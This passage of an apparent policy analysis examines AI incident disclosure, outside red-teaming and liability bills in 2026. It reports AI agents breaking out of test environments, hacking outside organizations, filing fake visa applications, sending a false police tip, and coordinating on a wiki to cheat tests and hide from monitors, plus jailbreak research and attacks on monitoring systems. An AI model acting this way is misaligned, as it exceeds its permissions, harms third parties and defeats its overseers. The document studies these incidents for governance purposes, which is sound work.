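OpenAI's later disclosures are better evidence of openness. OpenAI (2026) updated its first statement on July 28 to add that the agents had used exposed passwords and keys to enter four accounts at four other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners. On August 26 it admitted that in late May one of its teams had noticed agents leaving each other messages and getting online without permission. The people who handled a related security problem in early July hadn't understood what this meant. Lawyers who run breach investigations try to keep such admissions out of writing, but OpenAI published this one while several states were taking an interest in the breach.

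The account still had gaps because OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the logs of the agents' activity (Fortune, 2026). Nothing made public suggests that OpenAI lost them on purpose, though a company that feared lawsuits might want to lose such records.

### Anthropic searches its logs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On July 23, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and within a day it had found three incidents. In each, a model had broken into a real organization's systems during a hacking exercise because the testing environment, which should have been sealed off, was connected to the internet. Anthropic notified its testing partner and the three organizations on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

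In one case, the model had entered a database holding several hundred rows of an organization's data. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. This is the best evidence from 2026 that developers sometimes disclose incidents despite the risk of liability. Anthropic could probably have said nothing without being caught, and by telling the victims it alerted them to a possible claim against it.

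The timing made disclosure less damaging for Anthropic, because OpenAI had just described something worse. Anthropic listed how its own incidents differed and called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. A company that discloses second can look responsible by comparison, an advantage the first to disclose doesn't have.

Anthropic's review had also missed a batch of test runs. Staff discovered the batch in August while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator examining the incidents, and found in it a fourth break-in, dating from January, SecurityWeek reports. Anthropic disclosed the break-in in September. Most of the delay was the seven months before Anthropic found the incident, and the outside review seems to have shortened that delay.

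However, outsiders have only Anthropic's word for when it first noticed anything. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained in a follow-up letter that the company hadn't answered his question about whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner saw unusual activity before July 23.

The incidents interrupted some safety work. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The tests had become dangerous to strangers, which is a good reason to stop them under any liability rule, so counting the pause as a chilling effect of liability would be misleading.

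### The wiki incident OpenAI did not disclose

Beginning in May, OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a nearly dormant German site for programmers, and used it to exchange advice on cheating in their tests and hiding from human monitors. They made more than 15,000 edits. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that two outside researchers discovered the edits in late August by searching the open web. Reuters published the story on September 4 (Seetharaman and Satter, *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*), and OpenAI confirmed it a day later.

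OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that employees told Reuters executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and didn't say when it had learned of the incident. The researchers noticed that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after people connected with OpenAI visited the site, so some employees may have known by midsummer.

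OpenAI explained that it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow human intentions, and that it had already published similar cases. Hugging Face, by contrast, had gone through its normal procedure for security breaches. OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment and promised to publish one. Its own *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, does have a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders, but a wiki full of agents' messages may not have counted as critical.

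The wiki's owner could hardly have claimed much in damages from OpenAI. A more plausible legal worry is that disclosing the wiki would have helped other plaintiffs. If OpenAI knew about it before the July breach, Hugging Face or a state could have argued that the company had been warned and should have tightened its controls. But OpenAI admitted on August 26 that a team had seen warning signs in May, so by then staying silent about the wiki would have given it little legal protection.

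Concern about reputation fits the facts better. *OpenAI attempted to hide rogue AI agent behavior* (2026), a Reuters account in Taipei Times, reports that OpenAI tried to keep the incident secret while its executives were dealing with the fallout from Hugging Face. News of a second swarm of agents would have made the first look less like an accident. Ordinary corporate secrecy may have contributed too. Washenko (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* that, at the start of October, OpenAI fired three employees who had allegedly shared information with an outside AI safety group.

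Stan describes another pattern, in which OpenAI published categories of risk but withheld particular cases. Whatever the motive, publishing general findings carries less legal risk. Anthropic wrote in its safety report on Opus 5.5 that the model tried to escape a closed test environment in 1.5% of runs of experiments that it couldn't complete any other way. Researchers can use that figure but nobody can sue over it, whereas a dated account of a break-in at a named company gives that company a legal claim.

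### October 9

In late September, Anthropic discovered that a model it was testing had submitted a visa application through the State Department's public website in May and 19 more in August. An Anthropic model had also sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) says Anthropic contacted the State Department on October 8 and published a report late the next day. Anthropic's report confirmed the Philadelphia incident but gave no details about the other agencies. A State Department official said the department had processed none of the applications and nobody had hacked its systems. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) describes further meddling with government sites during tests.

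On October 9 the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, issued a statement to all AI companies, the task force's first "action" according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Companies had to immediately disclose incidents involving their models, cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, and "remedy any and all harm". The task force told Anthropic to be open with the affected organizations and the public, and called the process "not optional".

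The demand to remedy all harm made no exception for careful companies, so it resembled strict liability without a court to enforce it. The statement mentioned no penalties, and it didn't promise to keep reports confidential or out of lawsuits. Pilots report their mistakes to an agency that can't punish them, but one of the task force's co-chairs runs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. A developer that obeyed would therefore give its account of an incident to both possible plaintiffs and prosecutors.

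The statement also didn't define an incident. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases of model behavior that outside evaluators would consider problematic, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Most were not known to have hurt anyone, and in some the testers had been trying to provoke bad behavior. If companies took the demand literally and reported every case at once, the government would have too many reports to sort through, as happened with American banks' suspicious-activity reports. A week later, the task force had started work with a 120-day deadline and was still telling companies to report (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

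### What reporting laws required

The written laws are narrower than the White House's demand.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office (a public safety authority in the 24-hour case) |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Office in the state's financial regulator |
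| European Union | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | AI Office and national authorities |
| White House demand | "Incidents" | Immediately | Government, affected parties and the public |

California's law covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach caused neither kind of harm. The closest fit is the law's category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but this applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover events like these.

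California exempts its incident reports from records requests, so the public, including newspapers, can't get them that way. But the exemption isn't a legal privilege, and it doesn't stop an injured person from demanding the company's own copy in discovery.

European law comes closer to covering the 2026 incidents. Under a code of practice that OpenAI signed, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The Hugging Face breach looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. The wiki incident fits neither category well, which supports OpenAI's complaint about the lack of a standard. Companies report to officials rather than the public, but reporting gives them no immunity from claims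 for damages.

These deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so Anthropic's January break-in could stay hidden until August without the company missing any deadline. A developer that never searches its old logs can't miss a deadline either, and a short deadline with heavy fines would give it another reason not to search.

On September 7 the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but wouldn't say when. After the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Representative Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer. Without the date of the European report, we can't conclude that OpenAI tells officials only what the law requires, because it may have sent the report after Reuters published its story, when the information was already public.

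Benton (2026) describes members of the European Parliament urging the AI Office to use its new powers instead of waiting for companies to report incidents themselves.

### Did disclosure slow as the pressure grew?

By early September, 15 states had demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face breach, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating it. On September 9 Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI a list of questions and argued for compulsory independent audits. At the end of the month, senators from both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability.

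Disclosures became more frequent over the same weeks. In late September, OpenAI and outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, breached an Australian government website and tried to break into other sites. OpenAI also said it was pausing the training of its most capable models. Curi and colleagues noted in October that such disclosures from the big AI companies had been increasing. If legal threats discouraged disclosure, they did not do so enough to reverse this trend.

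But the number of disclosures is a poor measure of openness, because the number of incidents may have risen faster. Suppose a company finds 20 serious incidents in the spring and discloses five, then finds 100 in the autumn and discloses ten. Its disclosures have doubled, but the share it discloses has fallen from 25% to 10%. Outsiders can't see that fall because they know only about the disclosed incidents. Many of the tens of thousands of cases that Mills describes had not become public, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of them were serious.

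The delay between finding an incident and telling the victim is more informative, since it doesn't depend on how many incidents there were. OpenAI told Hugging Face one day after making the connection. Anthropic took three days in July and at least eight in October, if it found the visa applications by the end of September. The longer delay is consistent with a chilling effect, but three cases are too few to show a trend. Anthropic was also reviewing far more material in September than in July, and it may have needed the extra days to work out which agencies to call. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI was still notifying people whom its agents had affected less seriously, so one day was its fastest notice, not its usual one.

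Late detection explains much more of the total delay than hesitation does. The May visa application was about four months old when Anthropic found it, and the January break-in was about seven months old. Liability could still be partly responsible if companies had avoided looking earlier for fear of what they might find. Anthropic's search doesn't fit that explanation well, because it began two days after OpenAI's announcement, when the legal risk of finding something was rising. It seems more likely that the company hadn't thought to look earlier.

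None of this tests the effect of strict liability, which was still only a proposal. A new law would probably apply only to later incidents, so disclosing an old break-in didn't expose a company to it. Companies instead faced negligence suits, state investigations and possible fines. A company might have kept quiet to prevent a strict liability law from passing, because embarrassing incidents strengthened the case for one, but that motive would disappear once the law had passed.

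### What other developers may have learned

There is some reason for optimism in the fact that the two companies kept disclosing incidents through the summer and early autumn, although they could see the investigations coming. Anthropic notified organizations that hadn't known they were victims, and OpenAI published its own mistakes. But both are large, well-funded companies that market themselves as careful, so they had reputational reasons to be open that a smaller developer might lack.

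Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On a pessimistic reading, disclosure brought them trouble, and other companies noticed. After Anthropic came forward in October, the White House publicly called its agents' conduct fraudulent and gave it no credit for reporting. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. A developer that has not yet searched its own logs for similar incidents might well decide not to.

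Not all the trouble came from disclosure, though. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, following a suit by Florida in June, but Tech Policy Press says those suits concern harm ChatGPT allegedly did to its users, especially children. They would probably have been filed even if OpenAI had never mentioned its agents. The Hugging Face investigations would probably have happened too, since the victim had already gone to the police. The October suits and the news of the Commission's plan also came after the disclosures in the table, so neither can have influenced those disclosures. If these events do discourage companies from disclosing incidents, the effect will appear in 2027.

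Once discovered, the wiki cover-up also harmed OpenAI, probably more than a short announcement in July would have. But the agents had left thousands of messages on a public website, and most incidents leave much less for outsiders to find. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the intrusion. A company deciding whether to disclose a similar intrusion will weigh the trouble Anthropic had after October 9 against the small chance that anyone would find out.

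The Commission could still change that comparison. If it treats Anthropic more leniently for having searched its logs and notified its victims, other developers will have a reason to do the same. They will have a reason not to search their logs if it treats a company that reported its own break-ins no better than one whose break-ins reporters exposed.

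## AI testing: outside red teams and exchange between laboratories

Anthropic found its January break-in while collecting records for METR, so outside scrutiny can uncover incidents that a developer has missed. METR works by invitation, but many other researchers test AI models without one, and the developer can close their accounts or sue them.

### What a developer can do to a tester

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot that refuses to explain in English how to make a poison will explain it in Zulu. She opens an ordinary account and asks. The developer's usage policy forbids such requests whatever her reasons, so she has broken her contract. The developer can close her account without explanation and, in principle, sue her.

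Two federal laws add to an outside tester's legal risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, lets companies sue people who use a computer without authorization, though it is unclear whether tricking a model counts. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and a developer might argue that its safety filter is such a lock. Some violations of either law are crimes. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it concerns research on security flaws rather than on dangerous or biased answers.

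Longpre and colleagues reported in March 2024 that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. An artist who had found that its system copied existing images was suspended repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Suspended users got no refunds, and blanket bans on their credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

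The evidence that other researchers censored themselves comes from informal conversations among the paper's contributors and their colleagues. Some chose milder topics, such as text instead of offensive pictures. Some showed their results only to close contacts, and many waited to see what happened to the first people who tried a method. Much of the research used Meta's Llama models, which people could download and test on their own computers without risking the loss of an account. Longpre and colleagues admit that the sample was skewed because it left out people the risk had already deterred. They also wanted legal protection for their own work, and they had no count of abandoned projects.

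### The protections researchers asked for in 2024

Several developers already had safe harbors for outsiders who reported security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. These didn't cover researchers who tested whether a model would give harmful answers, for example by asking it about poison in Zulu. Meta and Anthropic also kept the sole right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith.

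Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two voluntary promises. One was a legal safe harbor, under which a company would not sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat their testing as authorized under the anti-hacking law and waive any conflicting terms of use. If someone else sued them, it would make it known that they had acted in good faith. However, a company can't waive criminal liability.

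A technical safe harbor would protect a researcher's account from suspension. Developers can't easily tell a researcher from a malicious user, so Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance. A company unwilling to share the vetting decision with outsiders could instead offer suspended researchers a transparent appeals process.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covered and report flaws promptly. They would keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid harming users or keeping other people's data. Anyone claiming the protection would have to show that they had followed these rules, so a criminal couldn't get it just by claiming to be a researcher.

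Under this safe harbor, the company gives up only its own claims against the tester, so accident victims lose none of theirs. The protections for implant suppliers and lenders did take claims away from other people.

### What companies and governments adopted

OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though the limits remained somewhat unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting software flaws, published a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against testers, to exempt them from conflicting terms of use, and to support them if others sue. The HackerOne safe harbor is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but it is voluntary and covers only the adopting company's own systems.

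In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI from the ban on bypassing technical locks. It accepted that the research was important, but found that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' terms and account suspensions, which a copyright exemption wouldn't change. Congress has passed no general protection for AI testers. California's frontier AI law protects some employees who report dangers, but not outside testers.

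The Copyright Office's reasoning also shows why this chilling effect is poor evidence against strict liability. The researcher fears that the developer will act against her, whereas strict liability concerns what the developer owes accident victims. Companies were suspending researchers before anyone had passed a strict liability law for frontier AI, so rejecting such a law would not make testers any safer.

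A developer's own liability may still give it a motive to use its power over outside testers. AI companies already face strict liability for copyright infringement, since they can infringe without meaning to or being careless. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for infringement, OpenAI argued that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence. The license for Llama 2 ended a user's access if the model's outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit. The artist Midjourney suspended had been documenting possible infringement. These are only a few cases, and the companies may have had other motives, but the cases suggest that strict liability for injuries could make developers less tolerant of uninvited testers, unless the same law protected the testers.

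### Competitors and governments as testers

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models, each relaxing some safeguards for the other, and published the results in August. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Both companies published some findings unfavorable to their own models, which a company worried mainly about lawsuits might have withheld.

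Contract terms nearly interfered with the tests. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its Claude models, saying that OpenAI staff had broken terms that forbid customers to use the models to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. A rival therefore needs the developer's permission too, like the researcher with the Zulu question, though it has far more bargaining power.

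The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced a broader arrangement in March 2025. Its members, which then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about flaws in models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. If one member finds a phrase that switches off its model's safeguards, it can warn the rest before criminals try the phrase on other members' models.

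Outsiders can't see how often members do this. The agreement was 16 months old when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic started searching its own logs only after OpenAI's public announcement. Apparently no private warning had prompted it to search earlier. But OpenAI may have had no useful warning to give, because the staff who noticed its agents' strange behavior in May didn't understand what it meant.

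Government testers have produced clearer results. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025. An attacker could combine them to take control of the computer the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

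### METR's redacted assessment

METR has had more access to developers than almost any other outsider. Its published work includes pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and in October 2026 METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses.

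In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators would examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. It had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outsiders.

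The weakness of this approach soon became clear when, from August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and interviewed researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

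To give readers some protection, METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR could publish criticism too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

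Even so, nobody outside could check the main estimate. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had warned in September that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on evaluators' opaque judgment. Her objection is strongest where the science is least settled, because other experts can't tell whether the evaluator interpreted the evidence correctly.

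Anthropic was more likely withholding information from competitors than from future plaintiffs, because the assessment concerned how the company speeds up its research. A rival would want to know that, while an injured person would have little use for it.

METR's earlier reviews support this. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, and judged the redactions "justified on balance" (METR, 2025). Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study whether AI agents inside the companies might escape control. None of the four withheld anything important to METR's conclusions, except where its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* noted otherwise. A company that mainly feared lawsuits would surely have redacted the evidence about sabotage and escape more heavily than the evidence about research speed.

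### An agreement to slow down

Antitrust law creates a different problem because it applies to cooperation itself. US law prohibits companies from agreeing with competitors to restrain competition unreasonably, and customers who win a suit can collect three times their losses. Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust liability might deter developers from testing models together or sharing safety information, even where the benefit was clear.

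On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that an agreement to progress more slowly than competition would require makes subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

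Suppose a court found that a slowdown had cost 50 million subscribers $1 a month each. After a year the loss would be $600 million, and the companies would owe three times that, or $1.8 billion. Sharing information about a flaw is much less risky. If Anthropic tells Google about a phrase that switches off safeguards, neither company's customers get a worse product.

Similarly, the plaintiffs don't object when a company decides by itself to slow down for safety, only when rivals decide to do so together, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. But they also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global slowdown. Lawyers may now hesitate to let staff sign such statements, even though the plaintiffs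 accept that companies may ask the government for regulation.

Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem, and his essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption or a new law. On September 15, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that cooperation had begun. Amodei and Altman could both be right, because Amodei wanted to coordinate the pace of development, while much other safety cooperation carries less antitrust risk.

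Federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and began asking for advice on new ones in February 2026 (American Action Forum, *Guidance on Business Collaborations*, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) told clients that, in the meantime, companies must judge each exchange of information without a clear safe harbor. ICLE, a think tank, wants the agencies to protect joint research by companies that together have no more than 25% of the market. That would do little to help the leading AI developers, whose combined share is almost certainly larger.

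*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, an analysis by the antitrust lawyer Miller, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a project, though its answer doesn't stop customers from suing. If companies register a joint research venture under a 1993 law, customers who sue over it can recover only their actual losses. Registration suits a joint testing program better than an agreement to slow down development. The 2015 cybersecurity law also protects companies from antitrust claims over sharing the threat information it covers.

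A broader exemption looks unlikely. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports an attempt in Congress to create one. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed clearer guidance.

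### Where strict liability would add to the obstacles

Some of the obstacles that people in the field name are better documented than others. They are ranked below by what each has visibly stopped.

| Obstacle | Who names it | What it has visibly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Independent researchers | Testing by people whose accounts companies suspended |
| Trade secrecy | Anthropic | Publication of most of METR's best evidence |
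| Antitrust | Anthropic's chief executive, Felstead | No known safety test or exchange |
| Product liability | Experts consulted by GAO | No known safety test or exchange |

Product liability might deserve a higher place, because its effects are hard to see. A company can publicly cite trade secrets, but it would look bad if it admitted that it was protecting itself from lawsuits by injured people. A project that lawyers reject at the first meeting also leaves no trace. But OpenAI and Anthropic gave outsiders considerable access in the autumn of 2026, while states were investigating OpenAI and senators were demanding liability. The companies may have needed evaluators' approval more after the summer's incidents, but fear of lawsuits evidently didn't outweigh that need.

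Strict liability would matter most when a test itself causes harm. This is a real danger, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. Sharing the loss would be especially hard in tests with the US government. The Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about sonic boom damage from a military plane, that people can't sue the federal government under strict liability. If a joint test injured someone and nobody had been careless, the developer would have to pay and could probably recover nothing from its government partner. A private evaluator could share the cost only up to the amount it could afford. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, which is a lot for a nonprofit but small compared with the damage a cyberattack can do.

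Evaluators can also leak secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. If the attackers had stolen a method for disabling a model's safeguards and used it to hurt people, a strictly liable developer might have had to pay even if it had chosen its evaluator carefully. That risk would give developers reason to insist that evaluators work on the developers' premises and equipment. Testing would continue, but it would be less convenient and perhaps less independent.

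Strict liability could encourage AI developers to warn each other about flaws. Suppose two companies each find ten flaws a year that also affect the other's model. Each flaw, if unfixed, has a 1% chance of causing $200 million of harm, so a warning prevents $2 million of expected harm. A strictly liable company would save $20 million a year from the other's warnings, minus the cost of the fixes. Even if a written record of the warnings added $5 million to its expected legal costs, it would probably keep exchanging them. Under negligence, it might owe nothing for a flaw it couldn't reasonably have found. A warning would then save it little, and would make it look careless if it failed to act. The benefit of strict liability depends on victims being able to trace the harm. It also depends on each company having warnings to offer, so a small laboratory that finds no flaws might not receive any.

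Strict liability might also reduce the need for the agreement that led to the antitrust suit. A company that must pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to delay a dangerous release even if its rivals don't delay theirs. The plaintiffs accept a company slowing down on its own. But it probably wouldn't delay for long if a competitor could take its customers, which is why Amodei wanted the companies to act together.

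## Bills for strict liability and for safe harbors, tested on the same situations

How much strict liability would add to these obstacles depends on details such as who counts as a developer and which harms the law covers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill from July 2026 that any American state could adopt. It would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models cause a catastrophe, which means any of the following:

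- 100 or more deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The bill adds up deaths, injuries and property damage over 12 months, so it would cover a developer whose chatbots caused 100 separate deaths in a year, as well as one whose model helped somebody release a deadly virus. The harm from OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was far below these thresholds.

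Victims could sue every frontier developer in the model's "chain of development". The chain includes the company that trained the original model, any frontier developer that significantly altered it, and any that published its weights. It excludes developers whose contributions were so remote that no reasonable jury could consider them a cause of the harm. Liability would be joint and several, and a company that paid for the whole loss could recover from the other developers in proportion to their contributions to the harm.

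Everyone else is exempt, including users, universities, cloud providers and companies that build products on the model. The bill doesn't name independent evaluators, but the exemption covers anyone who isn't a frontier developer in the chain. This exemption takes less away from victims than the 1998 exemption for implant suppliers did, because victims could still sue an evaluator for negligence. They could also sue the developer for negligence, which gives them a reason to demand its safety records.

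Under the strict liability bill, a developer would owe the same damages for a catastrophe regardless of how long it had worked on safety or whether it had reported or hidden earlier warning signs. The bill does not keep incident reports out of court. Strict liability still gives a developer reason to prevent a catastrophe, but little reason to disclose information that mainly helps other companies.

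The Future of Life Institute argues that frontier AI, like blasting, remains dangerous even with safeguards, and that victims can't be expected to prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence.

### Other liability bills

Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, so the draft is a strict liability proposal. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which sounds close to strict liability.

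The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, uses a fault-based rule. It would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. The bill covers both companies that develop agents and those that operate them, and liability can be civil or criminal, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

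The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senator Dick Durbin introduced with Hawley in 2025, combines fault with strict liability. Victims could sue a developer for careless design, for failing to warn them, or for breaking a promise about the product. They could also sue without proving carelessness, but only if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. The bill covers much smaller harms than the ARCH Act does, including financial loss and emotional distress.

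| Proposal | When a developer would be liable | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Catastrophe, even if the developer was careful | Model bill for states, July 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Harm to others, even if the developer was careful | Draft, October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |
| AI LEAD Act | Carelessness, broken promise or defect | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
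| AI Agent Accountability Act | No reasonable limits on hacking abilities | Introduced in the Senate, around October 1, 2026 |

None of these bills is law. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn also circulated a discussion draft that would require AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the draft as a move toward product liability.

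The AI LEAD Act could already affect whether a company discloses an old incident. According to a summary by the Senate Judiciary Committee, it would apply to any suit filed after it passed, even if the harm happened earlier. A developer that disclosed a break-in today might therefore have to pay under a law that didn't exist at the time. But the bill also gives developers one small reason to disclose. Victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, so a developer that stays silent may remain exposed for much longer.

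### The case for and against

The Trump administration supports liability but would mostly rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt whether existing law is strong enough. For example, the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own.

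In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (October 2026), Weil called for three changes that would make AI companies accountable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. He told Bloomberg that existing law may hold nobody responsible when an AI agent does something a person could be prosecuted for. In a commentary for LawAI, he argues that liability is well suited to AI because victims can often trace the harm to a particular system and company. If they can do so less often than he thinks, strict liability would deter less than he hopes.

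Supporters also expect liability to encourage safety work, which critics think it would discourage. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a financial incentive to find and test for risks before release. The Senate Judiciary Committee makes a similar case for the AI LEAD Act. Both arguments concern a developer's own tests more than joint research or disclosure.

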